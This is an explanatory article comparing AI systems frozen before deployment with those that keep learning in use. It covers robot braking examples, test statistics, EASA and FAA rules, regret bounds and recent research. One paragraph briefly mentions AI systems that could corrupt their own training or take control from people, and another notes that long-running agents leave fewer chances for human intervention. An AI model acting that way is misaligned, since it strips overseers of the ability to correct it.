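# Learning on the job or training in advance: how autonomous systems that adapt, and those that do not, go wrong

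## What it means to train a system in advance or let it learn on the job

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions with little direct human control, such as a delivery robot, a self-driving car, an aircraft autopilot or a software agent that runs errands on a computer. Engineers used to write the rules for most of these systems by hand. Many systems now acquire their behaviour from data through machine learning, and their designers have to decide when the learning should stop. If it stops before the system starts work, people use the same system they tested, but it may act badly in situations its training left out. A system that keeps learning on the job can adjust to those situations, but it may also change in ways that nobody predicted.

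### Models, training and deployment

A learning system is built around a model, a mathematical function that takes an input and produces an output. For a delivery robot, the input might be its speed and a camera image of the corridor, and the output might be the point at which to brake. The function contains adjustable numbers called weights, which determine the output for each input. A large model has billions of them. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, defines training in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning as optimising these weights for a given data set and task.

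Optimising requires a measure of success. In supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer, and the training program adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the model's output and that answer. Reinforcement learning uses a score, called the reward, instead of right answers. The system tries actions in a real or simulated environment, and the reward goes up or down with the results. The training program then changes the weights to make higher-scoring actions more likely. A robot might earn one point for each parcel it delivers and lose ten for each collision. The designer picks these numbers and may pick them badly.

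Engineers then test the model on examples they held back from training, since a good score on the training examples may show only that the weights fit those examples. Doing well on unseen data is called generalisation, though EASA uses the term only when the unseen data come from the same distribution as the training data, meaning roughly the same mix of situations. A test on dry floors is therefore good evidence about other dry floors but rather poor evidence about wet ones.

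Deployment is the period when a system does its real work. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system meets in training and those it meets in deployment. Google's *Production ML systems*, a course for engineers, gives the example of a model trained on sales from July and August to predict flower purchases. The model works for several months, then fails around Valentine's Day.

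### Where the line falls

*Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2023) examines how states can review the legality of weapons that learn in the field. It distinguishes offline learning, which happens only during development, from online learning, which continues once the system is in operation and changes how it behaves there. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes the same distinction.

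The weapons paper also points out that online learning, as usually built, changes the system's method but not its goal. Its example is a weapon that locates and shoots targets and learns in the field to aim slightly ahead of a moving one. But a system with a fixed goal can still learn harmful methods. The same weapon might learn that it hits more often when it engages targets closer to civilians, and the paper suggests a constraint against that.

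A fixed system, one whose weights and stored experience do not change during deployment, can still act differently in different circumstances. If the robot's training included wet floors and its camera can pick out a puddle, it will brake earlier when it sees one. It is responding rather than learning, because what it experiences today cannot make it brake earlier tomorrow.

### From fixed to continuously changing

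Some arrangements fall between a system that never changes and one that changes at every step, and many real products combine several of them.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are mostly trained in advance and then kept fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the sequence as four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing makes the evaluation useful because users get the same system that the testers examined. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ties each model name from its 4.6 generation onwards to a single snapshot of the weights and releases updated versions under new names. The developer, and sometimes an outside body, checks the system before release, and the result holds for as long as that snapshot stays in service.

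With periodic updating, developers repeatedly collect experience from deployment, train a new version separately, test it and release it, perhaps every few months. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Users work with a frozen CodeBot while its developers gather their feedback and prepare a second version, so the model that is learning is never the one serving users. w stays constant between releases and changes with each new version. Google uses "online training" broadly enough to include frequent retraining of this sort. By the stricter definition, periodic updating produces a series of fixed systems, each of which someone can test before it acts. Developers must build, test and release a new product each time, and shortening the cycle leaves them less time for each test.

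An agent can also learn while its weights stay frozen, by storing notes or past cases in an external memory that it retrieves and reads later. The formula becomes output = f(input, m; w), where w is constant and the memory m grows. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), the agent retrieves a relevant skill from a library, carries it out, and rewrites the library based on feedback. The Memory Company's *Learning on the Job* (2026) distils each task into plain-language rules, using judgments of the outcome and later corrections. The memory can change after every task, and no one has to approve a note before the agent acts on it, but a person can read the notes and delete a bad one.

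In the most adaptive systems, the weights themselves change during use. After each experience, the system computes a correction and adds it to the weights. In this version of CodeBot, the weights shift every time a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, so by the sixth month the model differs from the one the evaluators tested. Simple controllers with a handful of adjustable numbers have worked this way for decades. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that such learning had not yet arrived at scale for the most advanced language models.

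Researchers are working on language models that keep learning while in use. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment that trained Qwen3 models on twenty facts in sequence, writing each one into weights that the earlier facts had already changed, and measured how well the models could still use the earlier facts. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, reports on work by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a model with 27 billion weights adjusts its own weights. The researchers tested it by giving it a broken version of itself to repair. Both projects are some distance from a product that learns continuously from its customers.

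A system that learns on the job is hard to check, because every update creates a new version and nobody can fully test each one before it acts. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) ranks the loss of certification above computing time as the main drawback of learning in deployment. The benchmark report, the security review and the outside sign-off all refer to one specific set of numbers, and an update produces another set. The remaining option is to supervise the system during use. Google advises monitoring it continuously and being able to roll the model back to an earlier snapshot if a faulty job or corrupted data has spoiled it.

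### Two other uses of the same words

"Offline reinforcement learning" has a narrower meaning than offline learning. It is reinforcement learning from a fixed set of recorded experience, such as a year of logs from human-driven forklifts, so the learner cannot try an action to see what happens. The term describes only the source of the experience, and a robot first trained this way might go on learning in the warehouse after release. Conversely, a robot that practised by trial and error for a million simulated hours did what specialists call online reinforcement learning. If its engineers froze the weights before delivery, though, it is a fixed system, and its learning was offline in the sense used here.

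In mathematics, "online learning" means learning from one example at a time rather than from a whole data set at once. The learner makes a prediction, measures its error, and adjusts before moving on to the next example. IBM's *What is continual learning?* contrasts the ordinary method, which makes several complete passes over a stored data set, with training on a stream that the model processes only once. The mathematical definition doesn't require this stream to come from deployment. A program could work through an old file one line at a time, months before anyone used the result. But online learning in this sense often does happen on the job, because a machine at work receives its experience in order and usually has to act before the next piece arrives. The mathematics is therefore useful for studying systems that learn on the job.

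### A robot on a wet floor

Suppose a delivery robot has to stop on a line outside a door. It learned on dry floors that it needs 1.0 m to stop, so it brakes 1.0 m before the line. One morning the floor is wet, and the robot needs 1.6 m to stop.

The fixed robot slides 0.6 m past the line at every stop until the floor dries or someone replaces its software.

Now give the robot a sensor that measures how far it actually travelled while braking, and a rule that moves its estimate 20% of the way towards each new measurement:

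new estimate = old estimate + 0.2 × (measurement − old estimate)

After the first wet stop the estimate rises from 1.0 m to 1.12 m, and after the second to about 1.22 m. Each stop leaves 80% of the previous gap, so after n stops the estimate is 1.6 − 0.6 × 0.8ⁿ. After eight stops it is about 1.50 m. The robot now overshoots by 10 cm, and its overshoots over the eight stops total 2.5 m, against 4.8 m for the fixed robot.

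However, the first stop is the same for both robots, because the adapting robot has to slide past the line once before it has anything to learn from. If there were a glass door half a metre beyond the line, the fixed robot would hit it every time and the adapting robot would hit it once. Whether a single overshoot is acceptable depends on what is beyond the line.

Then the sensor develops a fault and reports half the true distance, 0.8 m for a stop of 1.6 m. The same rule now moves the estimate towards the false figure as steadily as it did towards the true one.

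| Stops made | Fixed robot's estimate | Adapting robot, sensor working | Adapting robot, after the sensor fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 m | 1.00 m | 1.50 m |
| 1 | 1.00 m | 1.12 m | 1.36 m |
| 2 | 1.00 m | 1.22 m | 1.25 m |
| 4 | 1.00 m | 1.35 m | 1.09 m |
| 6 | 1.00 m | 1.44 m | 0.98 m |
| 8 | 1.00 m | 1.50 m | 0.92 m |

By the sixth stop with the bad sensor, the adapting robot is doing worse than the one that never learned, and it is still getting worse. An engineer who had saved the earlier estimate could restore it if somebody noticed the problem. Nobody could tell from the robot's own readings, which show it stopping well before it needs to.

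The designer could choose a step other than 20%, but the difficulty would remain. With a step of 50%, the estimate reaches 1.60 m, to the nearest centimetre, after eight good measurements, but a single false reading then lowers it to 1.20 m. With a step of 5%, a single false reading does little harm, but the estimate reaches only 1.20 m after eight good measurements. The step size determines how quickly the estimate responds to both the floor and the sensor fault. A designer could forbid any estimate below 1.0 m so that the bad sensor could never make the robot worse than its fixed twin, but the robot could not then benefit from better brakes.

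Under periodic updating, one of the intermediate arrangements, the robot would overshoot by the full 0.6 m on the same floor all week while it recorded its stops. Its engineers could then compare the record with a tape measure and find the bad sensor before sending out a new estimate. Another arrangement, external memory, would let the robot store a note that wet floors need 1.6 m and keep its figure for dry floors. A running estimate is a single number, so when the floor dries, the robot that learned 1.50 m will stop half a metre short until it relearns the dry distance. However, a false measurement could get into the note as easily as into the estimate.

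People who build and regulate such machines disagree about these trade-offs. Some would end all learning before deployment, so that the machine in use is the same one that was tested, and would prepare it for wet floors by training it on them. Others expect machines to keep meeting conditions that their training didn't cover, and think a machine that repeats its mistake at every stop is the greater danger. Advocates of periodic updating would let the machine gather experience at work but change its behaviour only after a new version has passed its tests.

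## The case for fixing a system before it is used

Testers can spend months examining a fixed system and then hand the same system to its users. Most of the case for offline learning follows from this. The test results still apply after release, every copy behaves alike, engineers can reproduce a fault and trace its cause, and a manufacturer can withdraw a version that turns out to be bad.

### What a clean test supports

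Suppose the delivery robot makes 3,000 test stops and never overshoots its line. It might still have a small chance p of failing at each stop. If the stops are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the next, the probability of n clean stops is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%, and it is lower still if p is higher. Statisticians therefore say that the test supports a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

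The same reasoning gives a rule for any large number of trials. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support a failure rate below 1%, and 30,000 support a rate below 0.01%. A single failure among the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%. If engineers then corrected the fault, they would strictly have to start counting again, because the robot would have changed.

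The rule holds for the robot at work only if the robot doesn't change after testing and the stops it made in testing resemble those it will make at work.

Online learning breaks the assumption that the robot doesn't change. If its weights shift after every stop, the clean run describes the average of 3,000 slightly different versions, which don't include the one that starts work the next morning. Most updates are small, so that version will probably behave much like the last few, but engineers would need separate evidence to confirm this. For the robot on the wet floor, whose learning changes only its braking distance, they could get that evidence by testing every setting from 0.9 m to 1.7 m in 1 cm steps, which would take 243,000 stops (81 settings at 3,000 stops each). They couldn't test every possible setting of a model with billions of weights.

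Freezing the weights does not prevent failures caused by distribution shift, which breaks the assumption that the trials resemble the work. If all 3,000 test stops were on dry floors but one working stop in ten is on a wet floor, the trials give no information about those wet stops. The fixed robot overshoots at every one of them, so its failure rate in service is at least 10%, a hundred times the rate the trials seemed to support.

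Testing alone also cannot show that a system is safe enough when failures have to be extremely rare. In the rules that EASA has proposed for AI in aviation, "extremely improbable" means less than once in a billion hours of operation, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on the drone regulation site 120magl. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years of continuous flight by a thousand aircraft. So aviation engineers also rely on evidence about how they built a system. With ordinary software, they can trace each part of the design back to a requirement. They cannot do this with a trained neural network, according to the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which the US Federal Aviation Administration released in August 2024. The network may consist of thousands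 of weights doing basic arithmetic, and no designer can say which requirement a given weight serves.

EASA proposes a substitute called learning assurance, in which the developer shows that the data were correct, complete and representative, and that the training and its verification were sound. This gives offline learning an advantage beyond the 3/n argument, because an assessor can search a finished data set for gaps before release but cannot search data that the system has yet to collect.

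### Copies, faults and recalls

Because copies of a fixed system are identical, experience with one is evidence about all of them. Fifty robots that each make sixty stops a day provide 3,000 trials of the same system every day, so the evidence keeps growing after release. If the fifty learned separately, their behavior would diverge, and a clean record for one would be weaker evidence about the others. But identical robots also share every weakness, so all fifty would overshoot on a wet morning. Their stops that morning would not be independent either, so 3,000 of them would be weaker evidence than the rule implies.

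Fixed weights also make it easier to investigate an accident. An engineer can load the same weights, feed in the recorded speeds and camera images, and get the same mistake again. The engineer can then change one input at a time, such as by dimming the image or lowering the speed, until the mistake disappears. Some fixed systems, including most chatbots, choose partly at random among possible outputs, so the engineer must also record the random numbers, or repeat the input many times and count the failures.

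When a system that learns on the job has an accident, the investigator needs its weights from that moment. For a robot that adjusts one braking distance, a log of that number is enough. A model with 27 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, needs 54 gigabytes per snapshot, and it may change many times a day. Its designer could instead save the starting weights and every later experience, then replay the learning up to the accident. Either way, a learning system is traceable only if somebody planned for it and paid for the storage. This part of the case for fixed systems is about cost, so it is much stronger for large models than for simple controllers.

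A fixed system is also easier to withdraw. A manufacturer that finds a fault in version 7 can look up every robot running version 7 and put version 6 back. Anthropic ties each model name to one snapshot, so a customer who reports a fault can likewise name the weights that produced it. Robots that learn on the job each have their own weights, and the manufacturer may not know which of them have picked up the fault. It can return them all to an earlier snapshot, but they would lose everything useful they have learned since.

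### What aviation regulators have decided

Aviation regulators have built their plans for machine learning around fixed systems. EASA's 2024 concept paper covers only offline learning, with the model "frozen" at the time of approval. The paper is guidance for companies that expect to seek approval, so leaving out online learning does not forbid it.

EASA went further in NPA 2025-07, the proposed rules it published on 10 November 2025. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes the agency as saying that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments", though the agency qualified this with "at this stage". EASA expects learning to happen offline and companies to introduce each new model through a controlled, documented change. 120magl also lists online learning among the proposal's exclusions, along with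 systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

These rules are not yet in force. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the concept paper for comment in June. The draft adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no human present. Adding reinforcement learning does not by itself permit learning in flight, because a system can do all of that learning before release.

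The FAA makes the same distinction but calls the two kinds of system "learned" and "learning", because people might think "offline" and "online" refer to an internet connection. A company can establish the safety of a learned system during design. The FAA expects its existing regulations for aircraft equipment to be adequate for such systems, although companies will need new methods of showing that they comply. If the company retrains the system on data from service, each new version has to go through safety assurance again. For a learning system, FAA staff see no way to qualify each version, so any assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. They treat this as a research topic and suggest that it may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification.

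The industry's own standard also begins with fixed systems. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Its draft standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, deals first with offline supervised learning. The committee invited public comments in August and September 2025. Its slides from that August, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's work programme for the committee also includes a report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027.

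These decisions are good evidence that regulators have no accepted way of approving an aircraft system that learns in flight. They are weaker evidence that such a system would be more dangerous, since neither agency compared accident rates and both leave room to change their position. Regulators also do not regard freezing as sufficient. EASA will at first refuse even frozen models at the two highest levels of criticality, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, because it has little experience with them and some of the methods for checking them do not yet exist. Freezing an opaque system makes its behaviour repeatable but no easier to understand, and the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems whose inputs and decisions nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical work.

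### Keeping an ageing system within tested conditions

The main objection to fixing a system is that it is certain to grow out of date. Brakes wear, airports repaint their runways, and new kinds of vehicle appear on the roads. A fixed system goes on applying what it learned from older data, even as conditions gradually become less like those in which it passed its trials.

Supporters of fixed systems reply that operators can restrict a system to the conditions in which it has been tested. The FAA asks developers to consider, before approval, the whole range of conditions a product will meet during its life. If conditions later move outside that range, the FAA would handle the change through the same continuing safety programme that covers conventional equipment.

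EASA has turned this idea into a formal procedure. The developer first writes down the operational domain, the conditions in which the whole system is to work, including geography and weather. The developer then refines this into an operational design domain, a more detailed list for the part that contains the trained model. Engineers use the list to decide which data to collect for training and testing, and after release a monitor checks incoming data against its limits. An approved operating range is therefore a set of conditions that the developer has declared and tested and the regulator has accepted.

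One of the worked examples in EASA's concept paper is a visual landing guidance system, from a project with the company Daedalean. Such a system uses camera images to help an aircraft line up with a runway. With figures invented for illustration, its operating range might look like this:

| Condition | Approved range |
|---|---|
| Light | Daylight |
| Visibility | 5 km or more |
| Distance from the runway | 0.3 to 2 km, or up to 4 km if visibility is at least 8 km |
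| Runway | Paved, with standard white markings |

The limit on distance depends on visibility, because a camera needs clearer air to pick out a runway from further away. EASA provides for such linked limits. It also asks developers to consider cases where the system is not performing as it should, so the tests might include landings with a dirty lens. In service, if visibility fell to 3 km, the monitor would switch off the guidance and the pilot would land without it.

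Such a range makes the 3/n argument work again, because the trials then resemble the use. But the trials also have to cover the range in the right proportions. Suppose only ten of 3,000 test landings combined a low sun with the poorest permitted visibility. Ten landings without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate in those conditions is below 26%, so the 0.1% figure could be badly wrong for a pilot who often lands in them. To support 0.1% for those conditions too, the engineers would need 3,000 landings in them alone.

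The list can also omit a relevant condition. If an airport installs a new type of runway light that confuses the model, every condition in the table may still hold, and the monitor will leave the guidance on. EASA (2026) advised Asian and Pacific aviation authorities to ask applicants how they will detect data drift, a gradual change in the data a system receives, and how they will deal with unexpected behaviour after release. These questions are necessary because the declared range cannot cover conditions that nobody anticipated. The Cockpit Association also worries that a system at the edge of its range may make up an answer without alerting the crew.

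The restriction works best where something else can take over. A pilot can land without the guidance, and a delivery robot can usually stop and wait for help. A pilotless aircraft that is already flying when fog comes in still has to land, so either its approved range must include fog or its designers must provide another system that can handle it.

Restricting the conditions a system works in doesn't keep it from becoming outdated either. If the airport repaints its runway in yellow, the guidance can't be used there until engineers have trained and tested a new version. That is much better than a bad landing, but an operator whose equipment keeps switching itself off has a strong reason to ask for a system that works in more conditions, or one that can learn the new markings by itself.

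## The case for learning while in use

Testing could not have prepared the landing system for yellow runway markings that were painted after the tests ended. Supporters of online learning think most real work presents the same problem. They believe that the world contains more than any training set can cover, that it keeps changing after training ends, and that each workplace has facts no developer could have supplied.

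### A world larger than the learner

Khurram Javed and his former supervisor Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, defend this view, which they call the big world hypothesis. *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's page on a talk by Javed, says that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent lacks the capacity to represent the best behaviour, even with unlimited data.

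The delivery robot is a small example of the idea, since it stores only one braking distance. Suppose it makes 5,000 stops on a dry floor, where it needs 1.0 m, and then 5,000 on a wet floor, where it needs 1.6 m. Any fixed estimate between those figures misses the line by a total of 3,000 m, counting both overshoots and short stops, even if it was chosen with knowledge of the whole sequence. If the robot instead starts at 1.0 m and moves its estimate 1 cm towards each new measurement, it needs sixty wet stops to catch up, and its misses total 18.3 m. Its estimate never suits both floors at once, but is usually right for the floor it is on. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton gives this as the reason for learning continually, saying that a limited mind needs an approximation tuned to the part of the world it is in.

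An engineer could reply that the robot needs a second number and a camera that can see puddles. A fixed robot with both would never miss. The hypothesis therefore depends on there always being some further condition, such as worn brakes or an unusually heavy parcel, that the designers did not allow for. Sutton thinks this is obvious because the world contains many other agents, each with a mind to predict. That is plausible for a household assistant but much less so for a machine that does one job behind a fence.

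*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) states the hypothesis mathematically. It treats the agent as a program running inside the world it acts on, so the world has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent grows. In the problem it constructs, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. This is partly because of how the paper measures performance. Its measure, interactivity, rewards an agent for seeking out experience that it can predict only by continuing to learn, and the experiments calculate it by comparison with an agent that has stopped learning. The proof does not show that a delivery robot that has stopped learning must deliver parcels badly. In the experiments, deep nonlinear networks, the kind behind nearly all current AI, struggled to keep adapting, while simpler linear networks sustained their adaptation better as they grew.

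### What nobody could have supplied in advance

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), asked how a machine could absorb everything a new employee picks up, from a client's preferences to the way the company works. Sutton answered that people become useful at work because they encounter their own particular part of the world, which nobody could have taught them beforehand. A developer can find out in advance what people like on average, but not what the colleagues in a particular workplace like.

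The same argument has a commercial version. Gradient Flow's newsletter article *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces* counts more than twenty startups in the field. It says that when a deployed model makes a mistake, someone usually edits the instructions or closes the support ticket, and a similar mistake comes back later, so the system is often no better on day 500 than on day one. The article predicts that businesses will begin with stored memories and revised instructions, which a person can inspect and undo. It describes routine changes to the weights as a problem of trust that companies have yet to solve.

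Javed wants the weights to change separately for each user. He told Sequoia Capital that the coding tool Cursor already updates one of its models from use, but with data pooled from many customers. He would rather teach his own copy something specific than compete with what 100,000 other people want theirs to learn. Pooling tends to lose facts specific to one user, though separate copies would no longer share one safety record.

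The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and have done well. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to keep finding and fixing the differences between the simulator and the road, and asked why the agent should not do this itself. Sutton added that no simulator captures the friction and wear in a particular robot's motors. Both points are reasonable, but engineers who fix a simulator can test the car again before it carries anyone. Sutton and Javed also have a stake in the answer because they founded Oak Lab, a company meant to build agents that learn continually.

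Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that learning while in use could make systems safer as well as more capable. They want an agent to have one stream of experience lasting months or years, while most chatbots carry little or nothing from one conversation to the next. A fixed system can become "maladapted" when a part breaks or a pandemic changes how people live, but a learning agent could find a way round the broken part. It might also recognise that it was upsetting people and stop doing so.

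Silver and Sutton would let the reward change too. If a user asks to get fitter, the system might score itself on a mixture of heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the mixture according to how satisfied the user is. The system could then correct a badly chosen reward, though they admit that this is not guaranteed. They also accept that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents which move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

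Much of Silver and Sutton's evidence concerns trial and error in general, which a program can do before anyone relies on it. AlphaProof, a mathematics program, for example, began with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton also count an agent as learning if it adapts to feedback within its current input while its weights stay the same, so a frozen model with a good memory might meet some of their demands. Correcting a reward by trial and error works only if people notice the errors and can recover from them.

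### A guarantee for a learner that never stops

The mathematical support for online learning comes from results about regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. In each of T rounds, the learner makes a choice xₜ, which may be one number or a long list of weights. It then learns the loss function fₜ for that round and suffers the loss fₜ(xₜ). A method called online gradient descent makes the next choice by the rule

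xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − η gₜ)

Here gₜ is the gradient of fₜ at xₜ. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the learner subtracts it to reduce the loss. The step size η sets how far the learner moves. If the result is outside the set of allowed choices, Π replaces it with the nearest allowed one. The wet-floor robot's rule of moving 20% of the way towards each measurement is the case where η = 0.2 and the loss is half the squared error.

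The guarantee holds when the set of allowed choices is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and no two of its points are further apart than D. In addition, no gradient may be longer than G, and each loss function must be convex, which here means roughly bowl-shaped, with no separate dips in which a learner could get stuck.

Let u be the best fixed choice in hindsight. Returning to the allowed set never takes the learner further from u, so expanding the square of the distance after one step gives

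‖xₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖xₜ − u‖² − 2η gₜ·(xₜ − u) + η²G²

Rearranging this puts a limit on the middle term:

gₜ·(xₜ − u) ≤ (‖xₜ − u‖² − ‖xₜ₊₁ − u‖²) / 2η + ηG²/2

Because the loss is convex, fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(u), the learner's extra loss in that round, is no larger than gₜ·(xₜ − u). Now add up all T rounds. The distance at the end of one round is the distance at the start of the next, so these terms cancel in pairs and leave at most D²/2η. This gives

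regret ≤ D²/2η + ηG²T/2

A small step makes the first term large and a large step makes the second term large. Choosing η = D/(G√T) makes each of them equal to half of DG√T, so

regret ≤ DG√T

Intuitively, whenever the learner does much worse than u, its next step takes it closer to u, and it has only a limited distance to cover.

Suppose the delivery robot's estimate can lie anywhere from 1.0 m to 2.0 m, so D = 1, and the loss is the size of the miss in metres, so G = 1. Over 10,000 stops the formula gives η = 0.01, which is the rule of moving 1 cm at a time. Total regret is at most 100 m, or an average of 0.01 m a stop. Over a million stops the average would be at most 0.001 m.

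The derivation doesn't depend on where the losses come from, so the bound holds even if an opponent who knows the robot's rule chooses the floor before every stop. The 3/n rule for testing a fixed system works only if the trials resemble the later work, so the online guarantee is much stronger in this respect.

### What the bound leaves out

A system can have low regret and still perform poorly, because regret compares it only with the best fixed choice. Suppose the wet and dry stops alternate, beginning with a dry one. The robot raises its estimate by 1 cm after each wet stop and lowers it again after the next dry one, so it never gets near 1.6 m. Its misses total about 3,050 m, or roughly 30 cm a stop. The best fixed estimate misses by a total of 3,000 m, so the regret is only about 50 m, well within the guarantee. A robot that had stayed at 1.0 m would have done slightly better.

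The formula also uses the losses the learner receives, whether or not they are accurate. When the sensor reported half the real distance, the robot's estimate could have had very low regret on the false readings while the robot slid past every line.

The limits D and G ensure that the loss from any choice exceeds the loss from the best one by at most DG in any round. With D = G = 1 and 10,000 rounds, a regret of 100 could therefore consist of a hundred rounds that each went as badly as possible. If hitting a glass door is 10,000 times as bad as missing the line by a metre, the designer can increase G to account for this, but the bound grows by the same factor and still permits a hundred collisions.

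An average is the wrong measure for errors that nobody can undo. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable and rely on trying every possible behaviour. They replace the loss with the chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round, and multiply those chances together. A robot with a 99% chance of getting through each stop safely has an average shortfall of only 0.01, the same figure as before. Its chance of getting through 10,000 stops safely is 0.99 to the power 10,000, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴. For a 90% chance, the risk per stop would have to be about one in 95,000. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore aims for total regret that shrinks towards zero as the planned run gets longer, whereas DG√T allows it to grow.

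Plaut and colleagues let the learner ask a mentor what to do. They proved that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn, their algorithm's regret and its rate of asking both approach zero as the run gets longer. A robot could perhaps apply this by calling a supervisor before it tries an unfamiliar ramp, if it can recognize unfamiliar ramps and the supervisor answers in time.

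Physical machines raise a further difficulty, because what they do now affects what they face next. If the robot knocks over a rack at stop 40, its later stops become harder. The regret calculation scores the best fixed choice on those harder stops too, even though a robot using that choice might never have touched the rack. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (Chen, Ghai and colleagues, 2021) proves a guarantee that does account for the consequences of each action. Its controller learns to steady a machine whose workings it does not know, and the paper proves a limit on how far the machine can stray relative to the disturbances that hit it. But the limit grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the machine's state, such as its position and speed, and earlier work showed that no controller can avoid this. If each extra quantity only doubled the limit,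 going from three to twelve would multiply it by 512. The controller must also deliberately push the machine hard to see how it responds, which few people would want from a self-adjusting autopilot with passengers on board.

### When an average is good enough

Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) describes when this kind of guarantee would be enough. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so only average behaviour over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain. When conditions change, the system may behave badly for a while, but the damage stays small and retraining corrects its behaviour.

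Christiano expresses this with two quantities. The first, ρ, is the most that a single decision can change the outcome if the system behaves well afterward. The second, k, is the delay, the number of decisions made before the system has learned from a given piece of data. The goal is for the total shortfall over T decisions, compared with a system that does what people want, to grow no faster than ρk√T. This bound is useful only if ρk, the harm possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

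A delivery robot might make sixty stops a day in a hospital corridor where the worst possible stop does £5 of damage to the paintwork. If it learns after every stop, ρk is £5. If its makers update it once a week, k is 420 and ρk is £2,100, which the hospital might still accept. At the top of a staircase, where one bad stop could kill someone, ρk is far too high even when k = 1. Whether a machine meets the condition therefore depends as much on where it works as on how it learns. The condition also excludes any AI system that could quickly corrupt its own training or take control away from people, since retraining would come too late.

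Christiano was trying to isolate one part of the alignment problem, finding a good objective to train on, and was not recommending that companies let their products learn in use. He notes that the √T bound holds only for convex losses. Neural network losses are not convex, and his reasons for expecting something similar from them are informal. He also warns that decisions with low stakes individually can be unsafe together, because things could get worse in thousands of small steps, none of which people understand well enough to object to.

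One reader objected that a guarantee of doing almost as well as the best model training can find is little comfort if the person who would otherwise do the job is better than that model. Another observed that although the learner never has to cope with very unfamiliar conditions all at once, its training signal does. The robot doesn't have to anticipate the wet floor, but its sensor has to work properly in the wet. This seems the more serious objection for machines that learn on the job, since nobody may have tested the signal in the new conditions either. A later, more optimistic reader thought that existing techniques had largely solved the low-stakes problem. Even if that is right, it does not help the designer of a machine that works near a staircase, where a single mistake could do serious harm.

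### Simulated robots that update as they plan

In *AdaJEPA*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) tested learning in use on simulated robot tasks, where failures do no damage. Their system, built at New York University and AMI Labs, contains a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot will observe after each action. The robot uses the model to compare possible actions, carries out the first few steps of the best plan, observes the result and plans again. Designers usually freeze the model after training, but AdaJEPA takes one gradient step before each new plan to reduce the model's prediction error. The step uses the five most recent observations and normally changes only the last layers of the network. The update has the same form as online gradient descent, but the DG√T bound does not apply because the loss is not convex.

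In one experiment, the robot had to push a block into position. The researchers trained the model on four block shapes and tested it on three new ones. The frozen model did much worse on the new shapes, and updating nearly doubled its success rate there. Updating also raised the success rate on the four familiar shapes by more than 20 percentage points, because the model could specialise in the block in front of it. This fits the big world hypothesis, since a small model did better by adapting to its current surroundings, even when it had seen them in training.

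In another set of experiments, the researchers changed the physics in a familiar maze and, separately, trained a model on 25 maze layouts and tested it on five others. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached the goal with one of the two planning methods, averaged over three sets of 50.

| Test | Frozen | Updating the predictor's last layers | Updating its first layers |
|---|---|---|---|
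| Familiar maze, normal physics | 82.7 | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| Familiar maze, robot at a fifth of its mass | 77.3 | 80.0 | 82.0 |
| Familiar maze, 20 times the damping | 77.3 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| New mazes | 53.3 | 66.0 | 78.7 |

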